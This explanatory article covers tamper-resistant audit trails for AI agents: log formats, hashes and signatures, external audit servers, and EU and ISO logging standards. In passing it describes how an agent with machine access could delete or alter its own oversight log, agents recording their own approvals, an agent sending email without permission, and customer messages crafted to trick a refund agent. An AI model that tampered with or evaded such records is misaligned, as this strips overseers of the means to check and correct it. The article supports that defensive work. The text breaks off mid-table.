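# Tamper-resistant audit trails for AI systems: record formats, external audit servers and non-repudiation

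## What is an audit trail, and whom does it have to convince?

An audit trail is an ordered set of records kept so that someone can later check what a computer system did. Each entry, or audit record, describes one event, such as a login, a payment, a refused request or a component failure. The US standards agency NIST (1997) asked in a bulletin that a trail hold enough information to establish what happened and who or what caused it. In general that means the time of the event, the user, the command and the result. For decades these users were people, but they now include AI agents.

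An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking a series of actions. The model only produces text. When it needs to read a file, query a database or send an email, it writes a request, and a surrounding program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result. The functions the harness can call for the model are the agent's tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hearsay* that the harness also records what happened during the run. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, therefore usually holds a log of its own software's actions, written by that software.

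### Debugging logs and audit trails

An editable log is fine for most purposes. An engineer who wants to know why an agent got stuck has no reason to doctor it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes common agent monitoring products, such as the LangSmith and Langfuse dashboards, as tools for cooperative operators. The same party produces and reads the log, which stays editable.

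An audit trail has to convince people who were not present at the run and may have good reason to distrust whoever kept the log, such as regulators, customers, courts and accident investigators. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent deletes a company's live database. Investigators then have to establish which command ran, which safeguard checked it and whether a person approved it. In another of their cases, one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, harm follows, and the companies disagree about whether anyone had authorised the action. A log that either company could have edited does not settle that disagreement. Legislators have also begun to require logs. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic event recording.

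Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a smaller invented case. A firm states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, and the firm's mail gateway logged the delivery. But the authorisation server, the machine that issues permissions, has no record of a permission covering the email. Someone debugging the agent would see nothing wrong, since the email went out as requested. An outsider checking the firm's statement would need the authorisation server's log, which the agent did not write. If that log is complete, the statement was false. Zhao argues more generally that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

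### Who might falsify or lose a record

The oldest worry is the intruder. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) sorted people who misuse a system from within by how hard they are to catch using audit data. A masquerader, who uses someone else's password, causes unusual activity on that person's account. A legitimate user who abuses real access is harder to spot. The hardest to catch is the "clandestine user", who has seized supervisory control of the machine and can suppress the recording altogether. Analysing the remaining records hardly helps, because the analyst would have to look for something that is not there.

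An intruder who reaches the log can also rewrite existing entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues list four ways to do so: edit an entry, delete entries, change their order, or show different readers different versions of the history, which produces a forked log. They acknowledge that their system can protect only the entries recorded before an intruder takes full control of the machine, and cannot guarantee the truth of anything the machine records afterward.

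The operator can do all of this without breaking in, and may want to after an expensive incident. The US National Computer Security Center addressed a mild form of this problem in 1987. Its *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* let a system's security administrator choose which events to record, but said that administrators should not be able to exclude themselves from auditing.

An AI agent with permission to run commands on the machine that stores its log is also technically in much the same position as Anderson's clandestine user, whatever its aims. It might delete the log while clearing disk space. Zhao notes a less obvious weakness, that agents often record their own approvals. The agent's log may then be the only evidence that a person agreed.

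Finally, records can go missing without any wrongdoing. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, as released. It accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The remaining entries were all accurate, but nothing in them showed that anything was missing. This fault and a related one left tool calls out of the records of 19 of the 28 runs with one vendor's model. The researchers noticed only because their test environment separately recorded the traffic between the harness and the model.

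A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against another. Backups help after a disk failure, but an operator who wants to rewrite the log can rewrite the backups too.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often called its fingerprint. With SHA-256, the function that Bindschaedler and colleagues use, the fingerprint is 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and no published method can produce two different files with the same fingerprint. Someone who records a file's fingerprint can therefore check later that the file hasn't changed, without keeping a copy. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway computes the fingerprint of every attachment it delivers, so an auditor can compare it with the fingerprint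 of the document a person approved.

Computing a hash requires no secret, however, so anyone who alters a record can compute a new fingerprint and replace the old one. The method works only if the original fingerprint is stored where the forger cannot change it.

A message authentication code uses a secret key that two parties share. The writer computes the code from the record and the key, and the recipient repeats the computation and compares the results. A match shows that the record has not changed and that it came from someone who holds the key. If an operator and an auditor share a key, the auditor can be satisfied that a record came from the operator, but cannot prove this to a judge, because the auditor could have produced the same code.

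Digital signatures remove that difficulty by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them. A customer, a regulator and a court can all verify the same signed record, and none of them could have forged it. Signatures are therefore the usual basis for non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action or a message. The strength of that evidence still depends on who holds the private key. Anyone who steals the key can make valid signatures, and an operator who holds it can rewrite a record and sign the new version.

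### Integrity, authenticity and completeness

Records have integrity if they have not changed since they were written, and authenticity if they come from the writer they name. A trail has completeness if it contains every event it should. A hash can show integrity if its original value is kept safe. An authentication code or a signature can also show authenticity, as long as only the rightful holders have the key. None of the three shows completeness, because each can be computed only for a record that exists. Zhao observes that financial auditors have long made a similar distinction, testing separately whether the recorded transactions happened and whether the books are complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder.

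A harness can write a false entry, sign it and preserve it perfectly, so a signed, unaltered record isn't necessarily true. Dai and colleagues call a record "hearsay", after the courtroom rule, if only its writer vouches for it.

A trail is tamper-evident if a reader can detect a change to it, and tamper-resistant if the change is also hard to make. Cryptography alone can only make a trail tamper-evident, since a fingerprint does not stop anyone from deleting a file. Tamper resistance depends on where the records are kept and who can write there. For example, they can be kept on storage that allows no overwriting, or on a machine outside the recorded system's control. Operators like the word "tamper-proof", but it is a stronger claim than either, and Zhao lists it among the claims that no set of records can establish.

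### The parts of an audit system

The Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, divides security audit into six tasks, some of which go beyond keeping good records. The table follows the 2022 edition, and its last column illustrates each task with Zhao's emailing agent.

| Task | What it covers | For the emailing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generating records | Writing down each event with at least its time, type, outcome and, where applicable, the identity behind it | The gateway writes an entry when an email leaves |
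| Selecting events | Choosing which of the possible events to record | The firm logs external emails and leaves out internal ones |
| Storing | Protecting records from unauthorised deletion and change, and planning for a full disk | Entries go to a store that the agent cannot alter |
| Analysing | Searching automatically for signs of a violation | A rule looks for deliveries without a matching permission |
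| Reviewing | Letting authorised people read, filter and interpret the records | An auditor calls up all deliveries in March |
| Responding automatically | Taking a set action when analysis finds a possible violation | The system alerts a security officer and suspends the email tool |

The standard also states which tasks depend on others. Automatic alarms depend on analysis, analysis by fixed rules depends on the generated records, and generation depends on a reliable clock. An event that was not recorded will therefore neither set off an alarm nor turn up in a review. As a partial guard, the audit system must record when its own audit functions start and stop, so an intruder who switches recording off in the ordinary way should at least leave an entry showing it.

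The same six parts were already in the Common Criteria (1999) and remain in the current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The 1999 text also includes the choice between resistance and evidence, since it requires that a product be able to either "prevent" or "detect" unauthorised changes to stored records.

The standard has the product's own security functions generate records, which is reasonable when an independent evaluator has examined those functions. An AI agent's harness that no evaluator has examined gives readers no comparable reason to trust its records. The standard's application notes also recommend against storing records of administrators' actions locally, to deal with administrators who misuse their authority. For AI agents, the same reasoning leads to an external audit server, a separate machine that receives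 and keeps the records and that the recorded system cannot alter.

### From flight recorders to agent logs

The best-known ancestor of the AI audit trail is the aircraft flight recorder, introduced in 1958 for larger aircraft. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*). Cars and lorries later acquired event data recorders. Both kinds are built to survive a crash, and both overwrite their oldest data. They typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data in an aircraft and as little as 30 seconds in a car (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*).

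Computer audit trails originated in billing. James P. Anderson Co. found that its customer drew security reports from the same data as its accounts and sent most of those reports to data-processing staff. The firm proposed an independent trail for each major component of the machine, so that an intruder would have to subvert every component on the way to the target. It conceded that this also meant more work for whoever read the trails. By 1987 the National Computer Security Center was defining audit as recording, examining and reviewing security-relevant activity. It had also added deterrence to the goals of audit, which works only if users know that the trail exists and that someone reads it.

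Robotics researchers brought the two lines together in 2017, when Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the box as a device that would record the robot's internal state and other relevant data, so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a wrong decision. The 2022 draft standard by Winfield and colleagues specifies that it record sensor readings, motor commands and, ideally, decisions with their reasons. Data flow only from robot to recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot. Each record ends in a checksum made with a non-cryptographic hash, which catches accidental damage but would not stop a forger. The design suits an accident inquiry in which nobody has interfered with the recorder, but it is much less suited to a dispute with the robot's operator.

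Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a staged accident in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out the scene, one of them wearing the exoskeleton, a powered frame for the upper body. Volunteer investigators then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and read their testimony alongside the recorder's data, so they did not have to rely on the machine's record alone.

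*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of auditability for AI agents, under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during a run and after it. Developers should build the logging and deployers should configure it, including protection against tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their audit trails coherent.

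Dai and colleagues used a language model to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but each wrote the log itself, and one added a checksum that it also computed itself. The other thirteen kept nothing comparable. The model had to quote the file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor repeated the exercise and agreed about fifteen of the frameworks, but gave the other one partial credit.

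## Which events should an AI system record?

An operator decides what to log before anything has gone wrong, and investigators later have to work with whatever was recorded. The three most important classes of event are the system's actions, the limits it crossed or tried to cross, and the failures of its parts. Suppose a shop runs an AI agent that handles complaints. The agent may refund up to €200 per order on its own but needs a supervisor's approval for anything larger.

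### What the system did

A record of the refund agent's behaviour starts with the customer's message and the order history the agent looked up, followed by the agent's reply, its call to the payment tool and the result the tool returned. It also includes supervisors' approvals and their overrides, such as cancelling a refund or taking over the conversation.

Operators can easily overlook inputs when deciding what to log. If a customer's message contains text meant to trick the agent into paying, a log of payments alone will show the refund but not the reason for it. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that the European standards body CEN is processing in parallel. It lists three possible sources of log data: traffic between users and the system, traffic between the system and its components, and the system's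 use of stored or external data. The third would cover a refund policy that the agent read on the shop's website and that has since changed.

The draft also defines taking, releasing and transferring control of a system as separate events. The distinction matters when a person and an agent share a task. If a refund goes out a second after a supervisor opens the conversation, investigators need to know whether the supervisor had already taken over.

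### Limit violations, blocked and completed

Suppose the agent requests a €500 refund without approval and the payment tool refuses. The log should record the refusal, even though no money moved and the shop's accounts show nothing. Repeated refusals may mean that a customer is manipulating the agent or that its instructions are wrong. They also show that the limit works. Without these records, a reader cannot tell whether the limit stopped fifty attempts or an engineer had switched it off.

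Completed violations are harder to record, because the check that should have detected them is often the part that failed. Say the shop also caps refunds at €1,000 a day, and the day's total stands at €800. Two copies of the agent each request €200 at the same moment. The payment tool checks each request against the €800 total, finds it within the cap, and pays both. The total is now €1,200, but no component has reported an error. Someone can find the violation only by adding up the payments and comparing the sum with the cap, so the log has to contain the ordinary payments, the cap in force that day and any change to it.

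### Failures, including silent ones

Crashes, timeouts and memory errors are usually easy to notice, but the steps that follow them matter as much as the error. If the payment tool times out after sending a refund, the harness may retry and refund the customer twice. A log that keeps only the final success will show one refund. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, reports that the draft ISO/IEC 24970 requires logs to capture the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and the escalation and recovery steps.

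Model drift is more gradual. The model's performance worsens as the cases it handles become less like its training data, for instance when a clothes shop starts selling furniture. Because drift has no single moment of failure, it can be recorded as an event only when a monitoring program finds that the gap between recent and earlier results has passed some threshold.

A crashed logger cannot record its own crash, so another component has to monitor it, for example by checking for a short "still running" record every minute and raising an alarm if none arrives. CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 includes a subclause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies. The draft also requires the system's technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures such as a full log memory.

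Some hardware faults raise no event. AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications in parallel. The memory of data-centre accelerators usually holds extra check bits, which let the chip correct and report a single flipped bit. The arithmetic circuits often have weaker protection. A worn or slightly defective circuit can return a wrong product for certain inputs, and the program continues with the wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. If it affected the refund agent, the log would contain a strange reply with no error beside it, and investigators would probably blame the model.

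To log such a fault, an operator must first run a test that reveals it. One method is to run a calculation with a known answer on every chip at regular intervals and record the result. This catches a chip that fails consistently, but may miss one that fails only when hot or only on unusual inputs. Another method is to check the real work. When a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B to produce matrix C, the column sums of C should equal the vector of A's column sums multiplied by B. A difference larger than ordinary rounding error points to a fault. For matrices with thousands of rows, the check adds well under one per cent to the arithmetic. If the operator also logs which chip served each request, investigators can find other replies that the faulty chip may have corrupted.

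### What Article 12 of the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act specifies what logs are for but leaves most of the choice of events to providers. Article 12 requires automatic recording for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. According to VDE, the logs should reveal emerging risks and significant modifications to the system, let the provider follow the system's performance after sale, and help the organisation using it to monitor its operation.

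Article 12 sets a minimum list for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes programs that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those systems must log the following:

- the start and end of each session of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

For all other high-risk systems, Article 12 lists no specific events. It also sets no format and does not mention hashes, signatures or storage outside the provider's control, so a provider could comply with its wording by keeping an editable log. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

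These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

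The same regulation, whose text is in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also reduced the number of products that Article 12 covers. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Article 12 is not one of them. The European Commission can also limit the logging duty for other products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

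Motor vehicles were already on the list that machinery has now joined, so the recording duties for automated cars come from vehicle law. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, differs greatly from Article 12 because it sets out a fixed list of events. A recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. When the system switches off, the recorder must also log the reason, such as the driver turning the wheel. An investigator therefore knows which events to expect from any approved car. A fixed list suits a narrow task that engineers understand well, but it would be much harder to write one for a general-purpose agent that sends emails one day and edits a database the next.

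### The triggers in ISO/IEC 24970

Two draft standards give providers more detail than Article 12. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, groups the occasions for logging by trigger. The last column of the table shows how each trigger applies to the refund agent.

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | The payment tool times out |
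| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift | A monitor finds that the agent now refuses twice as many refunds as in spring |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | A supervisor cancels a refund |

Most systems will produce far more of these events than anyone wants to keep. CEN's text of the draft requires providers to consider risk when they decide which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones it should log. The level of detail can vary with circumstances. For example, a system might log its inputs more often during a cyberattack.

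This gives providers much discretion, and a provider may prefer not to log events that would embarrass it. As a partial safeguard, the technical documentation has to explain and justify the criteria for choosing events. An outsider who sees it can object to those criteria, which is hard to do when the only clue is a missing record.

### Missing events and irreversible harm in prEN 18229-1

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the second draft, is European. This May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. Its examples include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, processor use and security status. According to a note, an expected change that does not occur is also an event.

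Because of that note, the definition covers some of the most useful evidence in an investigation, including the logger's missing "still running" record and the permission that was never issued in Zhao's example of the emailed attachment. But a system can detect a missing event only if someone has specified what should happen and by when. For example, a program can check that every refund above €200 has an approval dated before the payment, but not that staff supervise the agent appropriately.

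Under the draft, a log should also let a competent authority or the provider verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. How traceable the system's operation must be depends on the possible harm. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. A tumour that an AI system misses on a scan may come to light only years later, whereas a shop can usually correct a wrong refund within days.

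The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so a log that omits events would fail that definition even if nobody had altered its entries.

The draft, however, defines "harm" narrowly, as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those. If a coding agent deletes a company's live database and the company only loses money, the provider has little reason under the draft's risk analysis to have logged the command. Operators who worry about fraud, contract disputes or their own losses will need to record more events than they list for regulators.

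### Two drafts and a deadline

Neither standard is final. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a text. StandICT.eu, a site that follows technology standards, still lists the international text as a final draft in its entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, and DIN, the German standards body, lists the German version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

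As Smith explains, the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the matching requirements of the Act. The Journal has cited at least one other AI standard, EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

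CEN's planned publication date for prEN 18229-1 is 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. The European Union has already postponed the dates once, and gave late standards as a reason. Providers that wait for the final text will have little time to build a logging system around it, and it is difficult to add events late in development if the product was not built to detect them.

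### Recording everything or recording by risk

The best argument for logging everything is that investigators can ignore a record they do not need but cannot recover one that was never made. The introduction to CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 supports much of this argument. It states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that an event's relevance can change as users, conditions and neighbouring AI systems change.

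According to the draft, logging also adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. How much this matters depends on the system. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 complaints a day and each produces 20 records of five kilobytes. That makes 200,000 records, or one gigabyte, a day, which costs very little to store. A robot that saves images from several cameras needs much more storage.

Even where storage is cheap, reading the records takes a lot of labor. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each record gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the shop would need about 70 reviewers to read everything. In practice, software will do most of the reading. A complete log also contains customers' private messages, including many that no investigator will ever need.

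Recording by risk keeps the volume down, but it works best for harms that occur at a recognisable moment, which discrimination often does not. Each rejection by a hiring system may look ordinary, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. A log limited to suspicious decisions would lack the ordinary ones needed for that comparison. The automated triggers for bias and drift also need these ordinary cases, because a monitor cannot detect a change without a record of what was normal. For such systems, a careful risk analysis leads back to recording every decision.

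A reasonable compromise is to write a short record of every consequential action and keep the full content only for some. The refund agent would log every tool call, approval, refusal and override, and save whole conversations when a payment was large or a check failed. The system could also hold the full content briefly and preserve it if an alarm goes off, much as a car's event data recorder keeps the last seconds before a crash. This works when the alarm comes quickly. If a customer complains after three months, the conversation may be gone, although the short records will still show what the agent did.

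Operators will need to revise their choice of events to log, and CEN's draft of prEN 18229-1 provides for reassessing it continually. The log should also record changes to the logging settings. If the number of logged refusals falls by half, the agent may have started to behave better, or someone may have stopped recording refusals. An auditor could not tell which without an entry for the change of settings.

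## What should each record contain, and in what format?

Each record needs enough detail for someone who wasn't there to understand it. If an operator logs a refused refund only as "Refund refused, 10:42", an auditor who reads the entry a year later can't tell how much the agent asked for, what the limit was that day, or which program refused.

### The common core

Most logs, whether or not they concern AI, share five fields: the time, the source, the type of event, its severity and its content.

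The timestamp should include a time zone and milliseconds, because an agent can make several tool calls within a second. Clocks on different machines drift apart, so timestamps alone may not show the order of events, and each record should include a reference to the earlier record it responds to. The source is the component that wrote the record, which may not be the component that acted. Event types should come from a fixed list, so that a program can count refusals without interpreting sentences.

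The severity field indicates to monitoring software how urgently someone should look at a record. Syslog, a long-established standard for system logs, has eight severity levels, from debugging detail to emergency. Severity is less reliable than the other four fields because a program has to assign the level before anyone knows the consequences. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that has no severity field. When an operator exports its records to syslog, the level is based on the outcome and every refusal becomes a "notice", so a refused refund of €740 would get the same level as one of €740,000.

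### A refund in four records

Suppose the shop has raised its refund agent's limit from €200 to €500. A customer returns a scratched wardrobe, and the agent requests a refund of €740. The limit check refuses. Sixteen minutes later a supervisor approves €620 instead. The harness then runs out of memory and restarts. In JSON, a common text format that pairs field names with values, the audit trail might look like this:

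```json
{"id": "r1", "time": "2026-11-12T10:42:07.114Z", "source": "harness",
 "type": "tool_request", "severity": "info",
 "agent": "refund-agent", "on_behalf_of": "support-team",
 "model": "model-v7", "harness_version": "4.2.0", "tool": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "A-1093", "amount": "740.00", "currency": "EUR"}}

{"id": "r2", "time": "2026-11-12T10:42:07.121Z", "source": "limit-check",
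 "type": "policy_decision", "severity": "warning", "responds_to": "r1",
 "policy": "refund-limits-v12", "limit": "500.00", "currency": "EUR",
 "verdict": "refused"}

{"id": "r3", "time": "2026-11-12T10:58:31.902Z", "source": "approval-service",
 "type": "approval", "severity": "notice", "responds_to": "r1",
 "approver": "supervisor-17",
 "approved": {"order": "A-1093", "amount": "620.00", "currency": "EUR"}}

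{"id": "r4", "time": "2026-11-12T10:58:33.470Z", "source": "process-manager",
 "type": "component_failure", "severity": "error", "last_record": "r3",
 "component": "harness", "error": "out_of_memory", "response": "restarted"}
```

Record r1 includes the arguments, which are the exact values that the agent passed to the payment tool. An entry stating only that the agent called the refund tool would look the same for a refund of €7 and one of €740. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to distinguish missing entries from incomplete ones. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that those entries contain. A log that lists every refund but keeps only one of four necessary fields in each entry scores 1 on coverage and 0.25 on fidelity.

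Record r2 includes the limit and the version of the policy that set it. If the shop raised the limit to €800 in December, an auditor who checked the November refusal against the new policy would conclude that the limit check had malfunctioned.

Record r3 includes the exact order and sum that the supervisor approved. If it contained only the word "approved", someone could later read it as approval of the original €740.

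Recording software versions helps engineers trace changes in behaviour. If wrong refunds begin on the day of a model update, engineers can see the connection only if the records include the model version.

The "on behalf of" field names the party that delegated the task. This is simple with one agent, but it becomes important when agents delegate to other agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents made the mistake. The architecture therefore puts the whole delegation chain in each action record, along with an identifier shared by all records of the same task.

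The four records don't show the result of the refund, which an auditor would certainly ask for. The harness restarted less than two seconds after the approval, and no record shows whether the €620 was sent before the restart. To avoid paying twice, the harness should query the payment provider after restarting to check whether the refund went through, and log the answer before trying again.

### Before or after the action

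A log can contain a verdict without showing whether the check came before the action. Under the first version of Sharif's format, from March 2026, a harness could make a payment, write "approved by policy" afterwards, and still meet the requirements. The August revision adds a mandatory field that states whether a program wrote the record before, during or after the action. Records of refusals must come before the action. High-risk systems need two records for every payment, one for the authorisation and one for the outcome.

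However, the new field is only a label chosen by the program that writes the record, and it can be wrong. The draft's own example marks a call to a sanctions-screening service as recorded before the call took place, but the same record gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the call ended. To be sure whether the record or the call came first, an auditor needs a timestamp from another source.

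### Rules that a log cannot settle

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and derive five dimensions of auditability. Each dimension supplies one part of that verdict. The last column of the table shows how the dimensions apply to the refund.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | In the four records |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The request is complete, but the payment's result is missing |
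| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The refusal, the approval and the restart appear as separate steps |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The amount, the limit and the approver are all there |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The records name the agent, the support team and the supervisor |
| Evidence integrity | Can a reader trust the record? | Nothing protects the records from editing |

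Their main formal result concerns policy checkability. Checking a log against a rule has three possible outcomes: the system complied, the system violated the rule, or the log cannot settle the matter, which makes the outcome undecidable. The outcome is undecidable if any one field that the rule requires is missing from every relevant record. For example, a rule may require a person to approve any refund above €500. If the approval service never logs who gave an approval, the log cannot show that a person did, however many entries it has.

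Omitting one field can prevent auditors from checking much of a rulebook. Suppose three of the shop's five rules depend on the refund amount. Auditors can then check at most the other two from a log without amounts, however many refunds it lists.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", since it follows almost directly from what "required" means. It is also slightly too strict. Suppose a rule requires both a supervisor's approval and payment to the customer's original card. If the log shows payment to a different card, the system broke the rule, even if the approver's name is missing. A missing field always prevents proof of compliance with such a rule, but not always proof of a violation.

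Before launch, an operator should write out each rule, list the fields needed to check it, and make sure some component records each one. Nian and colleagues leave open how to do this for rules about the meaning of the agent's words, such as "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer".

### What better records would cost

Nian and colleagues used their own tools to measure the delay that their program Aegis adds to tool calls. Aegis sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call against the operator's rules before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also writes a signed record with the full arguments, the output and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds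 to reply, so users would not notice the delay.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The researchers selected the attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Aegis would block attacks designed to get past it. The delay does not depend on which attacks they selected, and it undermines the objection that detailed records would make agents too slow. However, Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

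Nian and colleagues also scanned the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 possible security flaws. The scanner rated 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the 617, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that software with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan looked for security flaws and did not examine whether the projects log approvals or arguments.

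The number of real flaws may also be much smaller than 617, which is a count of warnings. The scanner put only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on another project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings, and automatic triage dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those came from OpenClaw's decision to trust its plugins, so the rate may differ for the other six projects.

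### Recovering authorship when the log is gone

Sometimes an investigator has no log. For example, several agents may have written parts of a report, which someone then pasted into an email without any record of who wrote what. Nian and colleagues tested a method that uses the wording itself to identify which agent wrote each part.

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a list of likely candidates. The method uses secret keys to shift these choices slightly, so that each agent's text carries a faint statistical pattern. An auditor with the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch, and marks a boundary where the pattern changes.

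In tests on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the contributions, with similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

One of the harder tests removed all agent identifiers. Attribution scores fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for the other methods tested. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, so the result is impressive only if the test used a stricter measure than plain accuracy. It probably did, because the other methods scored far below chance.

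The method also has to be in place before the text is written, and the team did not test it against anyone trying to erase the pattern. It recovers little besides who wrote the text. In the shop, it might show which agent wrote an apology to the customer, but not whether a supervisor had approved €620.

### Five formats compared

No finished standard yet specifies how to record all these fields. Three of the five main candidates are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the publisher of many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed.

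Sharif's format is the most prescriptive. Each record is a JSON object with twelve mandatory fields. The format defines seven types of action, such as a tool call, a delegation or an error, and five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. Each record also contains the fingerprint of the one before it, and may carry a signature. A record with only the mandatory fields takes up 500 to 800 bytes.

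To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs. The record of a tool call contains only a fingerprint of its arguments, so record r1 would not show the €740. An auditor could not check the spending rule from the trail alone, and the shop would have to store the arguments separately. The format has no field for a requested amount. In the draft's example, a £500 transfer, the sum appears as the "cost estimate" of the decision to approve it. The standard list of reasons for refusal does not include an exceeded limit, although operators may add their own codes.

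*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, draft of February 2026) instead keeps the content. It has separate entries for the user's messages, the model's replies, tool calls, tool results, the model's reasoning and system events. A signed envelope can protect the whole conversation. The draft supports JSON and CBOR, a binary format that carries similar data in fewer bytes. The draft suits coding agents particularly well because it can also record which lines of which files the agent wrote.

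Kühlewind and Birkholz concentrate on authority. They propose four types of record, for interactions with users, actions, delegations and changes in permission. The last type is unusual and lets an auditor work out what an agent was allowed to do at any given moment, because it gives the agent's permissions before and after a change, the cause of the change and the person responsible. The sample action record shows only that an agent created a calendar event, without the event's details or the result. The field names are placeholders, and Kühlewind and Birkholz list Verifiable Agent Conversations as the main candidate for recording dialogue.

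The draft ISO/IEC 24970 is more general. Its information model describes the content of log entries rather than a particular file format, so two products could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's log files.

Many developers will already know OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes the names used in monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI cover the model, the number of tokens, the name of each tool and the time each step took. Recording prompts, arguments and results is optional. The conventions suit debugging, for which operators often keep only a sample of runs, but a sample is of little use as an audit trail because it could omit most of the refunds a system issued.

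| Format | Encoding and protection | Useful for the refund | What the refund would still need | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Information model | A common description of log content | A file format | Final draft |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | JSON, hash chain, optional signatures | Verdict, reasons for refusal, human override, agent version | The €740 itself, from a separate store | Individual draft, August 2026 |
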